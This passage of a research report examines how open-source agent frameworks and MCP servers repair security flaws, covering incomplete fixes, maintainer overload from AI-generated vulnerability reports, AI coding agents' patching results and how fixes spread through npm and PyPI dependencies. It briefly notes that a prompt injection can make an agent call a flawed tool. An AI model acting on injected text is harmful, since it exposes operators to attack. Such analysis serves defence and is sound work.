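A smaller study found similar response times for MCP servers but fewer failed repairs. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 53 flaws in 45 open-source servers, 35 from the US National Vulnerability Database and 18 from the GitHub issues of popular servers. About half were command injection flaws. The researchers used Shen and colleagues' categories to class 33 cases (62.3%) as high priority and 8 as low priority. In another 9 cases the developers replied but did not repair the flaw, and in 3 they did not respond.

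The repairs took 37.3 days on average, compared with 30.3 in the earlier study. Shi and colleagues don't report a median, but it is probably well below the average, as it was for the agent projects. Unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended.

The two averages do not measure quite the same thing. Shi and colleagues measure from the earliest public report of a flaw to the commit that fixes it. If a maintainer worked on a private report for two months and committed the fix on the day the advisory appeared, the measured time would be zero. The measure also leaves out any wait between the commit and the next release, so the 37.3-day average understates the lag for flaws that were first reported privately or whose fixes had to wait for a release. Shen and colleagues describe what developers did after receiving a report, but they define their starting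 point less precisely.

Of the 41 repairs that Shi and colleagues examined, 4 left the flaw exploitable. They also describe an insufficient repair to Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to a simple text format. Attackers could make it fetch pages from inside a private network, much as they could with LangChain's sitemap module. The developer added a check that allowed only web addresses and refused private ones. A user then pointed out that the check was minimal and that attackers could evade it in the same ways as in the upstream project it came from.

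Incomplete repairs are an old problem in open-source software. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, studied fixes for 3,094 flaws in 682 projects, including the Linux kernel and PHP. They searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same CVE number or the original fix. After they set aside fixes that developers had simply delivered in several pieces within a day, 440 flaws had more than one associated change. They read a random sample of 50 of these and found that in 26 the first fix had been incomplete. Applying that share to the 440 gives

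(26 / 50) × 440 / 3,094 ≈ 0.074

or about 7% of all the flaws. With a sample of 50, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 5% to 9%. A further 5% or so of the fixes introduced new errors.

| | Shen and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and Paxson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50 popular agent projects | 45 MCP servers | 682 open-source projects of all kinds |
| What counts as a repair | Any of six actions, including a warning | Changes to the software; no warnings among the 41 | A change to the project's files that the vulnerability database links to the flaw |
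| What counts as a failure | The researchers judge that attackers can still exploit the flaw | The researchers judge that attackers can still exploit the flaw | The developers later made another change to complete the fix |
| Share that failed | 27% (43 of 159) | 10% (4 of 41) | About 7% |

Without the 17 warnings and moves, the first figure in the bottom row falls to 18%. At that rate, we would expect seven or eight failures among 41 repairs. Shi and colleagues found four, a difference that could easily be chance, so the row does not show that maintainers of agent software fail four times as often as others.

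Li and Paxson's figure is a lower bound. Their method finds an incomplete fix only if somebody noticed the gap, closed it, and mentioned the original flaw or fix when doing so. It might well have missed the PALChain repairs, because each gap received its own CVE number. Researchers who test whether an attack still works will find failures that the developers never noticed.

Comparing flaws within Shen and colleagues' data gives better evidence, because one team applied one definition throughout. Repairs failed for 46% of the flaws in which a model's output went unchecked into a tool and for 11% of the others. Agent software seems harder to repair mainly where the model's freedom to act is itself the feature. Its other flaws are familiar ones, and maintainers fix most of them about as well as other developers do.

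The size of the repairs supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Repairs to MCP servers changed an average of 203.6 lines of code in 3.3 files, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that the repairs require real understanding of the program. In Li and Paxson's data, the median security fix changed 7 lines, and 70% of fixes changed a single file. Comparing a mean with a median exaggerates the difference, because a few very large changes can raise a mean considerably. Developers also sometimes include unrelated work in the same change, which makes the fix look larger.

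Incomplete fixes also occur under strict review. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) analyses 2,626 cases from a project that handles security fixes more strictly than ordinary ones.

Incomplete fixes can also go uncorrected for months. Developers in Li and Paxson's sample took a median of 181.5 days to complete one, and the gaps between the last three PALChain records were 140 and 111 days. Until then, an operator who promptly installed the first fix is still exposed and gets no warning from a scanning tool.

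## How much maintainers can handle

Even after a maintainer agrees that a reported flaw is real, fixing it takes time, and in a small project the same person also reads all the other reports. When reports arrive faster than maintainers can handle them, the backlog grows even if the maintainers are willing to fix every flaw.

### A queue with a fixed number of hours

Suppose that *a* reports arrive each month. Maintainers spend *t* hours on the triage of each one, which means reading it, reproducing the behaviour and deciding whether it is a flaw. A share *v* of the reports prove valid, and each valid one takes another *r* hours to repair, test and release. The work arriving each month is then

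W = a × (t + v × r)

and the backlog grows whenever W exceeds the hours that the maintainers have.

In a hypothetical project, volunteers have 80 hours a month between them. They receive 40 reports a month and spend two hours triaging each, which leaves no time for repairs. If a quarter of the reports are valid and each repair takes six hours, fixing the ten valid ones would take another 60 hours. After a year, 120 confirmed flaws remain unfixed.

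The volunteers would do better to finish each valid report before opening the next. A report then takes 3.5 hours on average, so they can handle about 23 a month and fix nearly six flaws. The other 17, about four of them valid, stay unopened, and their senders get no reply.

Valid reports take more of maintainers' time than invalid ones. With 80 hours a month, maintainers can handle about 35 reports if only 5% are valid, but only 10 if all are. That time is much better spent on the 10 valid reports, which lead to ten fixes, than on the 35, which lead to fewer than two. But far fewer reports can overwhelm a project when they describe real flaws.

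Waits also tend to lengthen suddenly as the number of incoming reports nears what maintainers can handle. In the simplest model with random arrivals, the average time from a report's arrival to its completion is 1 / (*c* − *a*) months, where *a* is the number of reports that arrive each month and *c* is the number the maintainers can complete. If they can complete 23 a month, the average is about ten days when 20 reports arrive each month and a month when 22 do.

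GitHub's review of advisories is a real example of a queue of this kind. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal et al., 2026) found that until about April 2026, GitHub's staff reviewed advisories almost as soon as projects published them. From May they fell steadily behind, even though they reviewed 1,560 advisories that month, over five times their usual number. The median wait for projects' advisories entering the database rose from 0.4 days in January to 41.4 days in September.

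### Who does the work

Staffing figures for open-source projects are scarce, especially for agent frameworks. Segal and colleagues give a rough indication for software of all kinds. The 7,647 repositories they could link to reviewed advisories belong to 5,019 owners, of whom 1,894 (38%) are individuals and the rest organisations. Ownership is an imperfect guide to staffing, since an individual's project may have many helpers and an organisation's may depend on one unpaid person.

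Agent software ranges from frameworks owned by Microsoft and Google to the MCP servers that Padilla traced mostly to individuals. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, had 629 reviewed advisories by 23 September 2026, the most of any project in Segal and colleagues' data and more than two for every day of the year so far. At the invented project's eight hours per valid report, handling them would take more than three people working full-time, not counting time spent on invalid reports.

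Maintainers of older projects report the same pressure. The team behind OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets roughly 70, according to Poireault's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Torvalds blamed the overlap between reports, since people who run the same AI tools separately tend to send in the same findings. Maintainers have to read each duplicate report to find out that it needs no new fix.

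More people are also sending reports. *SoK*, a study of AI and a decade of vulnerability records (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), counted 10,326 people and groups credited with finding flaws in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. First-time finders received 70% of the credits. Linux developers now ask that bugs found with a language model be treated as already public, which saves the developers the work of keeping them secret.

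### Invalid reports at curl

Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, is the best-known case of a project receiving invalid security reports. Its maintainers confirmed only about 5% of the reports they received in 2025, according to figures cited by Lbath and colleagues. If each report took two hours to triage, they would spend 40 hours for every real flaw they found. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, ended its bug bounty programme in January 2026, blaming the number of poor AI-written reports. When a report takes almost no effort to produce and might earn a bounty, people have little to lose by submitting a bad one.

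The reports then improved. By October 2026, Stenberg was describing a high volume of high-quality reports, most of them about flaws of low or medium severity. That month Stenberg published a post called *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Judging by the title, Stenberg wants curl to handle minor flaws publicly, which would save maintainers the work of private coordination.

Many reports still do not describe vulnerabilities. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that searches for flaws in projects whose maintainers sign up. By early November, curl had published 34 reports from the service and had determined that 19 of them did not describe vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). A Chinese news report, 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), adds that curl confirmed six as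 low-severity vulnerabilities. Some of the rejected reports may describe ordinary bugs worth fixing.

By contrast, Lbath and colleagues cite a confirmation rate of 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. Part of the difference probably comes from what each project counts as a vulnerability.

The AI model's severity ratings do little to help maintainers decide which findings to read first. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings that Anthropic's model Claude and the maintainers gave the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

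### Fix times have barely changed

The CVE catalogue gained 89,749 records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Lbath and colleagues found almost no matching rise in repair times. They sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme that gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw and publishes the dates of each report and release. The median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. For flaws that outsiders reported in Google's Chrome browser, the median fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 in 2026.

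These medians cover only the flaws that someone fixed. In the invented project, the volunteers could keep answering 23 reports a month just as quickly while hundreds of others piled up unopened, and the median would not change. The figures also come largely from companies with paid security staff, so they are good evidence that such companies have coped so far but weak evidence about volunteers.

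The Zero Day Initiative's most recent quarter has the highest median in the series, at 148 days. The data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws, so the jump may be chance, but a queue that had just reached its limit would produce a similar one.

### Which reports get fixed

Lbath and colleagues also collected, for several programmes, the share of reports that led to a fix. Some of these programmes use fuzzing, which automatically feeds software unusual inputs until it crashes.

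| Programme | What it does | When the fixes were counted | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Fuzzing built into the projects' own workflow | Within 90 days of each report | 23,907 | 71% |
| Project Zero | Google's researchers send selected reports | February 2022, for 2019–2021 | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Google's AI agent; selected reports | October 2026 | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | AI system; selected reports | February 2026 | 62 | 58% |
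| syzbot | Fuzzing of the Linux kernel; reports in bulk | Within 90 days of each report | 8,387 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | AI-assisted search of open-source software; reports in bulk | November 2026 | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after outside review | AI findings that a security firm has checked | November 2026 | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | AI findings without that check | November 2026 | 3,216 | 5% |
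| XBOW | AI agent reporting through the bounty platform HackerOne | June 2025 | 1,060 | 12% |

Bulk reports to outside maintainers led to fixes in 5% to 26% of cases, compared with 58% to 94% for selected reports and OSS-Fuzz. Lbath and colleagues warn that the way a report arrives cannot explain the whole gap, because the programmes also differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports. Project Zero sent only 376 reports in three years and chose them for their importance, so maintainers might have fixed most of them however they had arrived.

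OSS-Fuzz and syzbot are the most comparable, since both use fuzzing and fixes for both are counted within 90 days. Maintainers fixed far more of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz reported, which fits the idea that they fix more when the reports are part of their own workflow. But syzbot tests only the Linux kernel, where bugs may be harder to fix.

Some of the newer programmes have had little time to collect fixes, but that alone probably does not explain the low patch rates. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May, of which maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November it had reported 5,087, and maintainers had patched 629. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those after more than five months. Anthropic has since dropped some duplicates from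 its totals, so the true maximum may be somewhat higher.

Anthropic (2026) received responses to 3,635 of its 5,087 reports (71%), but only 12% of the reports had led to a patch. Most of the unpatched reports had therefore received a response. Some of those responses will have been rejections, and others came from maintainers who have accepted the flaw but not yet fixed it.

On the available figures, popular agent projects do better than the bulk programmes. Developers acted on 72% of the flaws in Shen and colleagues' sample, though the sample leaves out private reports that went unanswered. PraisonAI released fixes for a very large batch of flaws.

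### Two counts of Anthropic's fixes

The dashboard on Anthropic's website shows a total of 629 fixes of the company's findings. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in the ledger on the same website, which is a public list of individual findings. Both figures are from the same date.

The ledger omits most details of a finding until its disclosure period ends. At first it shows only a string of characters computed from the report, which outsiders can use later to check that Anthropic did not alter the report. The ledger adds a status and severity ratings after Anthropic notifies the maintainers, and it names the project only at the end. Some flaws that maintainers have already patched may therefore still be listed as "disclosed".

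Garrity's earlier count for VulnCheck supports this explanation. In September the ledger had 202 entries marked as fixed, and Garrity could attribute them to 113 projects, so their disclosure periods had probably ended. But Anthropic has not confirmed this, and Garrity found other mismatches between Anthropic's lists that suggest record-keeping errors.

The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck reports 15 more fixes since September, while the dashboard total rose by 208 over about the same period, from 421 to 629. The dashboard is probably the better guide to how many flaws maintainers have patched, but outsiders can check the ledger more easily.

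VulnCheck also compares its count of 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, which gives a fix rate of 0.6%. Those findings are candidates, and Anthropic had not yet reported 87% of them to a maintainer. Among the 5,087 flaws it had reported, the fix rate is 12% by the dashboard and 4% by the ledger. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) likewise concludes that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a reading the figures do not support.

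The unreported candidates show a second queue, at the finder's end. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of all 37,966 candidates, reported or not, and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. Anthropic is limited by human capacity to validate findings, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Removing that limit without any change at the projects would mostly move the backlog to the maintainers.

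Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. These findings are real, but they add to maintainers' work without giving users more protection.

### Whether AI can relieve the shortage

Coding agents, which edit software on a developer's instructions, already help with some repairs. Segal and colleagues searched project histories for changes that credited such an agent, then checked whether an advisory cited them. They found 448 advisories citing changes that explicitly credited an agent, and another 21 where the change only added instructions or settings for one. Together they made up 1.0% of reviewed advisories in 2025 and 4.1% in 2026, with monthly shares of 6.4% to 9.9% from July to September. Actual use is probably higher, because developers don't have to disclose an agent's help and a project can lose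 the credit when it merges a change.

GitHub did not review these advisories any faster. Those that projects had published on GitHub waited a median of 7.4 days for review, compared with 6.0 days for other advisories from the same months. The wait is counted only from when maintainers publish their advisory, so it doesn't show whether the agents saved them time.

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, tested how well coding agents repair flaws in which a language model plays a part. They built a working attack for each of 101 flaws and gave the agents a description of the flaw and the vulnerable code. The best combination, the OpenHands agent with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex model, correctly repaired 54 of the 101 flaws in one attempt each. It repaired 8 of the 28 prompt-injection flaws (29%) and 46 of the other 73 (63%).

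Over 70% of the patches that failed at the checking stage either left another way to attack or broke the software. For a LlamaIndex flaw similar to the text-to-SQL one, the agent's patch passed the model's query through a standard formatting function, which left the query just as harmful. In Vanna, a library that draws charts with code a model writes, another patch blocked the attack with rules so strict that normal charts stopped working. PALChain's human developers had struggled with the same choice between a filter with gaps and one that blocks useful work.

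These results understate what AI can do now. OpenHands repaired only 9 of the 101 flaws with GPT-4o, an older model, and labs have released much stronger models since GPT-5.2-Codex. Lbath and colleagues cite OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for partner companies, where 0.53% of fixes were later withdrawn. That is a very good result, although the rate doesn't include incomplete fixes that nobody noticed.

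The benchmark also shows that people can take longer to check a patch than an agent takes to write it. OpenHands took about four minutes and cost about 44 cents per attempt. Ma and colleagues then had five people check every patch independently. They spent about 500 hours in total on just over 1,000 patches, or about half an hour per patch. A maintainer who knows the code might need less time, but would have to check the bad patches as well as the good ones.

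In the invented project, suppose an agent writes the patches, so each valid report takes the volunteers two hours of review, testing and release instead of six hours of repair. If all reports are valid, the volunteers can handle 20 a month instead of 10. If only a quarter are valid, they can handle 32 instead of 23, which is still short of the 40 that arrive. Without the agent, cutting triage from two hours to half an hour per report would let them handle all 40, with no time to spare. Patch-writing tools therefore help most where the reports are already good. Elsewhere, projects first need finders to check each report before sending it.

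OSS Scanner sends proposed fixes with its reports (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). Maintainers seem willing to use such help. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers merged 69% of the patches that Patch the Planet submitted but had fixed only 24% of the flaws it reported. The programme may have written patches mainly for maintainers who had already shown interest, so the difference doesn't prove that supplying a patch makes a fix more likely.

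AI has increased output most clearly at companies that repair their own code. Lbath and colleagues found three vendors that shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate, and Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Such companies can assign staff to review the patches and decide when to release them, while a volunteer project that receives the same patches from outside still has to find someone to do this. Segal and colleagues suggest that making patches easier to produce could lengthen the review queue by encouraging people to propose more changes, but they did not measure this.

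AI may also take over more of the checking. In one test that Lbath and colleagues cite, a language model agreed with a careful human reader on 85% of fixes, which is useful for sorting patches but leaves too many errors for a maintainer to rely on the model alone. After the review, someone still has to choose which older versions to repair, make sure the change does not break users' programs, and publish the release. Anthropic's definitions of a patched flaw differ on whether this last step is required. On its dashboard, a patched flaw is one for which maintainers have released a fix, but its glossary requires only that a patch has "landed", which can mean that the fix is in the project's code but not yet in a version users can install.

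## How a fix passes to dependent projects, forks and copies

After maintainers release a fixed version of a framework, the projects built on it still contain the old one. How soon a project gets the fix depends largely on which versions of the framework its developers accept, which they state in a line in one of the project's files.

### Ranges, pins and lock files

Most packages follow semantic versioning, in which a version number such as 1.4.2 consists of a major, a minor and a patch number. Maintainers should raise the patch number for a bug fix, the minor number for new features that leave existing programs working, and the major number for changes that may break them. A dependent project lists the packages it needs in a manifest file, with a constraint on the version of each. In npm's notation, a project whose developers started with version 1.4.2 has these main options:

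| Constraint | Accepts 1.4.3 | Accepts 1.5.0 | Accepts 2.0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4.2 (exact pin) | No | No | No |
| ~1.4.2 | Yes | No | No |
| ^1.4.2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| >=1.4.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When someone installs the project, a package manager such as npm or Python's pip normally chooses the newest version that the constraint allows. If the framework's maintainers publish a fix as 1.4.3, a project with any of the three ranges gets it at the next fresh install, with no action from its developers. A project with an exact pin keeps the flawed version until a developer edits the manifest.

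A developer who installs new versions without reviewing them is trusting the maintainers not to break anything. Semantic versioning does not require releases before version 1.0 to stay compatible, and LangChain was at 0.0.247 when it removed PALChain from its main package. Developers who build on such early releases have good reason to pin the version they use.

Many applications also have a lock file, which records the exact version of every package at the last update. This keeps developers and servers on the same code, but it delays fixes. Even if the manifest accepts 1.4.3, the application stays on 1.4.2 until someone updates the lock file.

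Most of the packages in a lock file are indirect dependencies, which the project needs only because one of its other dependencies does. *A Large Scale Analysis of Semantic Versioning in NPM* (Pinckney, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average npm package had 168 dependencies, direct and indirect. A project's developers may never have heard of most of their indirect dependencies, and the version constraints on them are in other people's manifests.

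### A fix that has to wait for a plugin

Suppose an application uses an agent framework and a plugin for it, and the plugin's developers have pinned the framework at version 1.4.2. On day 0, the framework's maintainers release 1.4.3, which fixes a serious flaw.

If the application is written in Python, its developers cannot install 1.4.3 alongside the plugin on day 1. The plugin accepts only 1.4.2, and a Python environment, the set of packages that a program runs with, normally holds only one version of each package, so pip rejects the combination. The application's developers can wait, remove the plugin or maintain a modified copy of it themselves. If they wait, the plugin's developers might release an update on day 30, and the application's developers might finish testing and release their own on day 50. The adoption lag would then be 50 days, and the plugin's pin on 1.4.2 would account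 for the first 30.

With npm, they could have upgraded on day 1, because npm can install 1.4.3 for the application and put a separate copy of 1.4.2 inside the plugin's folder. But the plugin would still run the flawed copy, and an attacker who can reach the flaw through the plugin could still exploit it. A developer who looks only at the application's manifest will see 1.4.3 and may think the flaw is gone. A scanning tool that reads the lock file will find both copies.

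npm and some newer Python tools also let the application's developers override the pin and force 1.4.3 on the plugin. This closes the gap at once if the plugin works with the new version. The plugin's developers have not tested that, so the application's developers have to.

### Measuring how far behind a project is

Researchers call the distance between the version a project uses and the newest one available its technical lag. They measure it either in time or in versions. Decan, Mens and Constantinou (2018), in *On the evolution of technical lag in the npm package dependency network*, define the time lag of a dependency *d* at time *t* as

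L(d, t) = t − min { release date of r : r ∈ M(d, t) }

where M(d, t) is the set of missed releases, those already published whose version numbers are higher than any the constraint allows. If there are none, the lag is zero. A project's lag is the largest among its dependencies. The lag in versions is the number of missed releases. On day 20 of the example, the plugin is 20 days and one version behind.

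Technical lag is an imperfect measure of danger, as an example adapted from theirs shows. A project accepts only patch updates to version 1.0.0 of a package. The package's maintainers publish 1.1.0 on day 50, 1.0.2 with a security fix for the old series on day 80, and 2.0.0 on day 90. On day 90 the project is running 1.0.2 and has the security fix, yet its lag is 40 days and two versions. A project with no lag is also exposed if nobody has fixed the flaw yet.

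### What the npm studies found

Nobody has published comparable measurements for agent frameworks, so the best baseline is research on npm. Decan and colleagues examined 1.4 million releases of 120,084 packages, up to November 2017. Typically, about a quarter of dependencies and two-fifths of releases lagged behind. From 2015 onwards, the releases that lagged were seven to nine months behind on average. A quarter of them were under 52 days behind, and another quarter were over 284 days behind. The sample excluded packages with no updates since the start of 2017, so npm as a whole was probably further behind.

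Those figures cover all updates. Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues (2019) tracked only security fixes, and a later version of their work extends the data to August 2020. They followed fixes for 617 flaws through 416,582 dependent packages. When the fix was in a package's newest series of releases, direct dependents took a median of 164 days to adopt it. Packages at the second step took another 157 days, and those at the third took another 130, so a package three steps away can easily wait more than a year for a fix.

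Direct dependents adopted fixes for high-severity flaws after a median of 91 days, compared with 194 days for medium-severity flaws. But the median for low-severity flaws was 123 days, so severity alone can't explain the differences. All these medians leave out dependents that never adopted the fix.

Many dependents were slow to adopt fixes because they had already fallen behind. When a fix came out as a patch release, only 21% of direct dependents could take it as a patch. Another 59% had to move up a minor or major version to get it, and the rest removed the dependency. For a project several versions behind, a ten-line security fix comes with months of other changes that may break something.

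Maintainers add to this problem by bundling fixes with other work. In a sample of 231 fixing releases that Chinthanet and colleagues checked by hand, the median fix was 10 lines long and the median release changed 219 lines. Just under two-thirds of these releases were patch releases. Pinckney and colleagues found that almost all security fixes across npm were patch releases, but they also describe a release of the package xmlhttprequest in which one line fixed a serious flaw and 892 lines changed. Its maintainers numbered it as a minor release, so any project that accepted only patch releases missed the fix.

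Pinckney and colleagues report much faster spread. They used npm itself to reconstruct what a fresh install would have contained on past dates, and followed 888,294 cases of an update passing to a dependent package. In 90% of cases the dependent received the update instantly, because every version constraint between the two packages allowed it. When a constraint blocked an update, developers usually removed the block within a day, often because the same people maintained both packages.

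The two teams sampled different things, which helps explain why this result is so far from a median of 164 days. Pinckney and colleagues chose only dependents that were fully up to date with the package just before the update. These projects are the most likely to have flexible constraints or attentive developers. When the team looked at the latest version of every package, 63% had at least a quarter of their dependencies out of date. Among packages with any outdated dependency, half were at least 174 days behind on average. The number of dependencies explains some of this, since a few blocked updates among 168 packages leave a project partly outdated.

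A fresh install is also the best case, because an application with a lock file would not have received those updates instantly, and neither would a program that was already running. The 90% figure shows how well version ranges can work for libraries whose developers use them, but it is much weaker evidence about finished agents.

*Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026), the newest npm study, suggests that the exposure is still large. Of 1,077,946 randomly sampled packages, 21.6% had at least one known flaw somewhere in their dependency network. Seven flaws accounted for a quarter of the cases, and 23 for half. On average, databases published a flaw about 19 days after its fix was available. A project with a flexible version range and no lock file could therefore have the fix before its developers heard of the problem, while developers who had pinned the version would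 have had no warning to act on.

Many agent frameworks are written in Python, so patterns seen in npm may not apply to them. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) cites a study of 1,396 reports, which found that flaws in PyPI packages were broadly similar to those in npm packages, with some differences due to PyPI's policies. A Python environment can hold only one version of each package, which probably makes blocked updates more common than in npm. Adoption of fixes can also be slow outside npm. In Maven, the main registry for Java, the group of direct dependents most at risk took a median of 249 days to adopt a fix, according to *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025), although this group made up only 4.5% of cases.

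### Dependencies in AI software

Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, mapped the dependencies among 13,486 packages, mostly from PyPI, for building and running language models, and traced 180 known flaws through them. On average, a flaw affected 8 packages at the first step, 142 at the second and 238 at the third.

A few very widely used packages raise the averages. The medians for the same three steps were 3, 5 and 31, while one flaw in transformers, a library for running models, reached 1,336 packages. Most flaws in AI packages therefore reach few dependents, but a few reach a large part of the field. Agent builders are also exposed to flaws in the packages they depend on. A test version of Langflow had 19 dependencies within the map, the most of any package.

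*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the public repositories of 52 language models and found merged changes that addressed a vulnerability in only 9 of them (17.3%). These repositories hold the code for models, not agent frameworks. Some were probably published to accompany a research paper, with no plan to maintain them, so a framework with paying customers should address vulnerabilities more often.

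In the repositories that did respond, half of the 79 dependency updates came within 11 days of the fixed release, and the slowest took 502 days. The 11-day median is far shorter than the 164 days in npm, but it covers only the most attentive projects.

Of the 33 repositories with a list of required versions, 25 allowed at least one version with a known flaw. Liu and colleagues also report that 19.8% of exact pins were vulnerable, compared with 28.5% of ranges, but this difference doesn't show that pinning is safer. The researchers counted a range as vulnerable if it included any flawed version. A fresh install from a range such as "4.0 or later" can therefore bring in the newest, repaired release even though the range counts as vulnerable, whereas an exact pin to a flawed version always installs the flaw.

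Coding agents now choose many dependency versions. Singla, Amusuo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates*, compared 117,062 dependency changes that agents and people had proposed in popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with an already published flaw in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. In both groups, a fixed version existed for more than four in five of these flawed choices.

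The agents' mistakes were also harder to undo, because the nearest safe version was a major version away in 36.8% of them, compared with 12.9% for people. This is plausibly because models tend to suggest version numbers that were common in their training data, which may be years old. Overall, the agents' changes removed 826 vulnerable dependencies and introduced 924, while people's changes removed 1,975 and introduced 659.

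This comparison can't show that agents are worse than people at the same job, because people may have set out to fix vulnerabilities more often, so Singla and colleagues treat the human figures only as context. Coding agents have also improved greatly since the team collected its data. The error seems easy to prevent, since a program can check each proposed version against the advisory databases before anyone merges it.

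### What automated update requests do

Dependabot, a tool built into GitHub, automates part of the work of passing a fix to dependent projects. It monitors a project's dependencies and opens a pull request when a newer version appears or an advisory covers the installed one. A pull request is a proposed change that developers can accept with a click. The project's own automated checks then run on the new version. Deciding whether that version is safe to use takes time, but the edit itself is usually trivial. In the model repositories, 80% of the vulnerability-related changes added one line and deleted one.

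Dependabot helps less with that decision. *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* (2024) found that 58% of the checks run on Dependabot's requests only built the software, so a successful check may mean only that the program still builds. Another 17% ran tests, but the paper cites a finding that projects' tests often cover their dependencies poorly.

Security updates can also be hard to notice among routine ones. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) covers 540,665 Dependabot pull requests, of which 37,313 (6.9%) were security updates. A developer who gets used to ignoring the rest may miss a security update. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) describes how projects can now also make Dependabot wait before proposing new releases, which gives others time to notice a malicious one.

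Dependabot can propose only versions that exist. In the plugin example, it could open a pull request for 1.4.3 on day 0, but the request would fail until the plugin's developers removed their pin.

### When an outdated dependency is harmless

A developer may be right to ignore an update. A flaw is usually in one function of a package, and a project that never calls that function is not exposed. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (Kaplan and Qian, 2021) cites a report in which 73.3% of outdated dependents did not use the vulnerable code. Hu and colleagues likewise caution that their map shows where flawed packages are present but not where attackers could use them.

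That share probably applies less well to agent software, where it would mean that about three in four warnings about outdated packages are false alarms. In ordinary software, a developer or an analysis tool can trace the calls in the code to see whether any reaches the flawed function, but in an agent, the model picks a tool while the program runs. A flaw in a tool the agent doesn't have is harmless, but if the tool is on the agent's list, a prompt injection may be enough to make the model call it.

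A flawed dependency that is harmless now may not stay that way, because developers may start using the flawed function a year later without remembering the warning. Kaplan and Qian note that developers who have confirmed the flaw doesn't affect them also take longer to update, and every missed version makes the next urgent update harder.

### Fixed in the code but missing from the release

Even a developer with flexible version ranges and no lock file sometimes has no fixed version to install. Maintainers usually make a fix on the main branch, the copy of the code where they develop the next version. If they support older series, they have to copy the fix to each one (backporting) and then publish a new release.

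Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the security company Orca Security, searched popular projects for flaws that maintainers had fixed on the main branch but not in the latest release. He describes finding serious ones in an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026). The maintainers mostly knew they were fixing a vulnerability and often named the advisory in the description of the change. That made the missing fixes easy for Nisimi to find, and attackers can search for them in the same way.

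Nisimi blames the gaps on manual work. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and small teams tend to put new features ahead of release tools. Some teams had created a label for changes that needed backporting and then never used it. Nisimi says a wider automated scan returned thousands of results, though some may be wrong. The scan was an open-ended search, not a sample, so it can't show how common the problem is.

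The same delay occurred in 2012, when the maintainers of socket.io, a networking library, merged a security fix on 27 April and released it 89 days later, according to Chinthanet and colleagues. In May 2026, Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting sqlite-mcp package* (2026) reported that a fix for a small MCP server for SQLite databases was in the project's code but "not yet published". All released versions were affected, so updating promptly would not have protected an operator.

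Backports are worthwhile where maintainers make them. When a fix was available in an older series that the maintainers still supported, direct dependents in the npm data adopted it after a median of 89 days, compared with 164 days for fixes in the newest series. The statistical effect was small once flaws were separated by severity. Still, it makes sense that people adopt a fix sooner when they don't have to move to a new series to get it.

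Linux distributions do this kind of backporting on a large scale. Debian's developers keep each package at the same version for the life of a Debian release and add security fixes to it. *Uncovering and Mitigating the Impact of Frozen Package Versions for Fixed-Release Linux* (2024) found that 27.3% of the fixes were in place before the flaw's CVE record appeared. The others took 147 days on average, and longer once volunteers had taken over a release from Debian's official security team. Few agent projects have an organisation like Debian's.

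### Abandoned MCP servers

If a project's maintainers have stopped work, the projects that depend on it may never get a fix. MCP servers are the clearest example in agent software, and the best-known case involves Anthropic.

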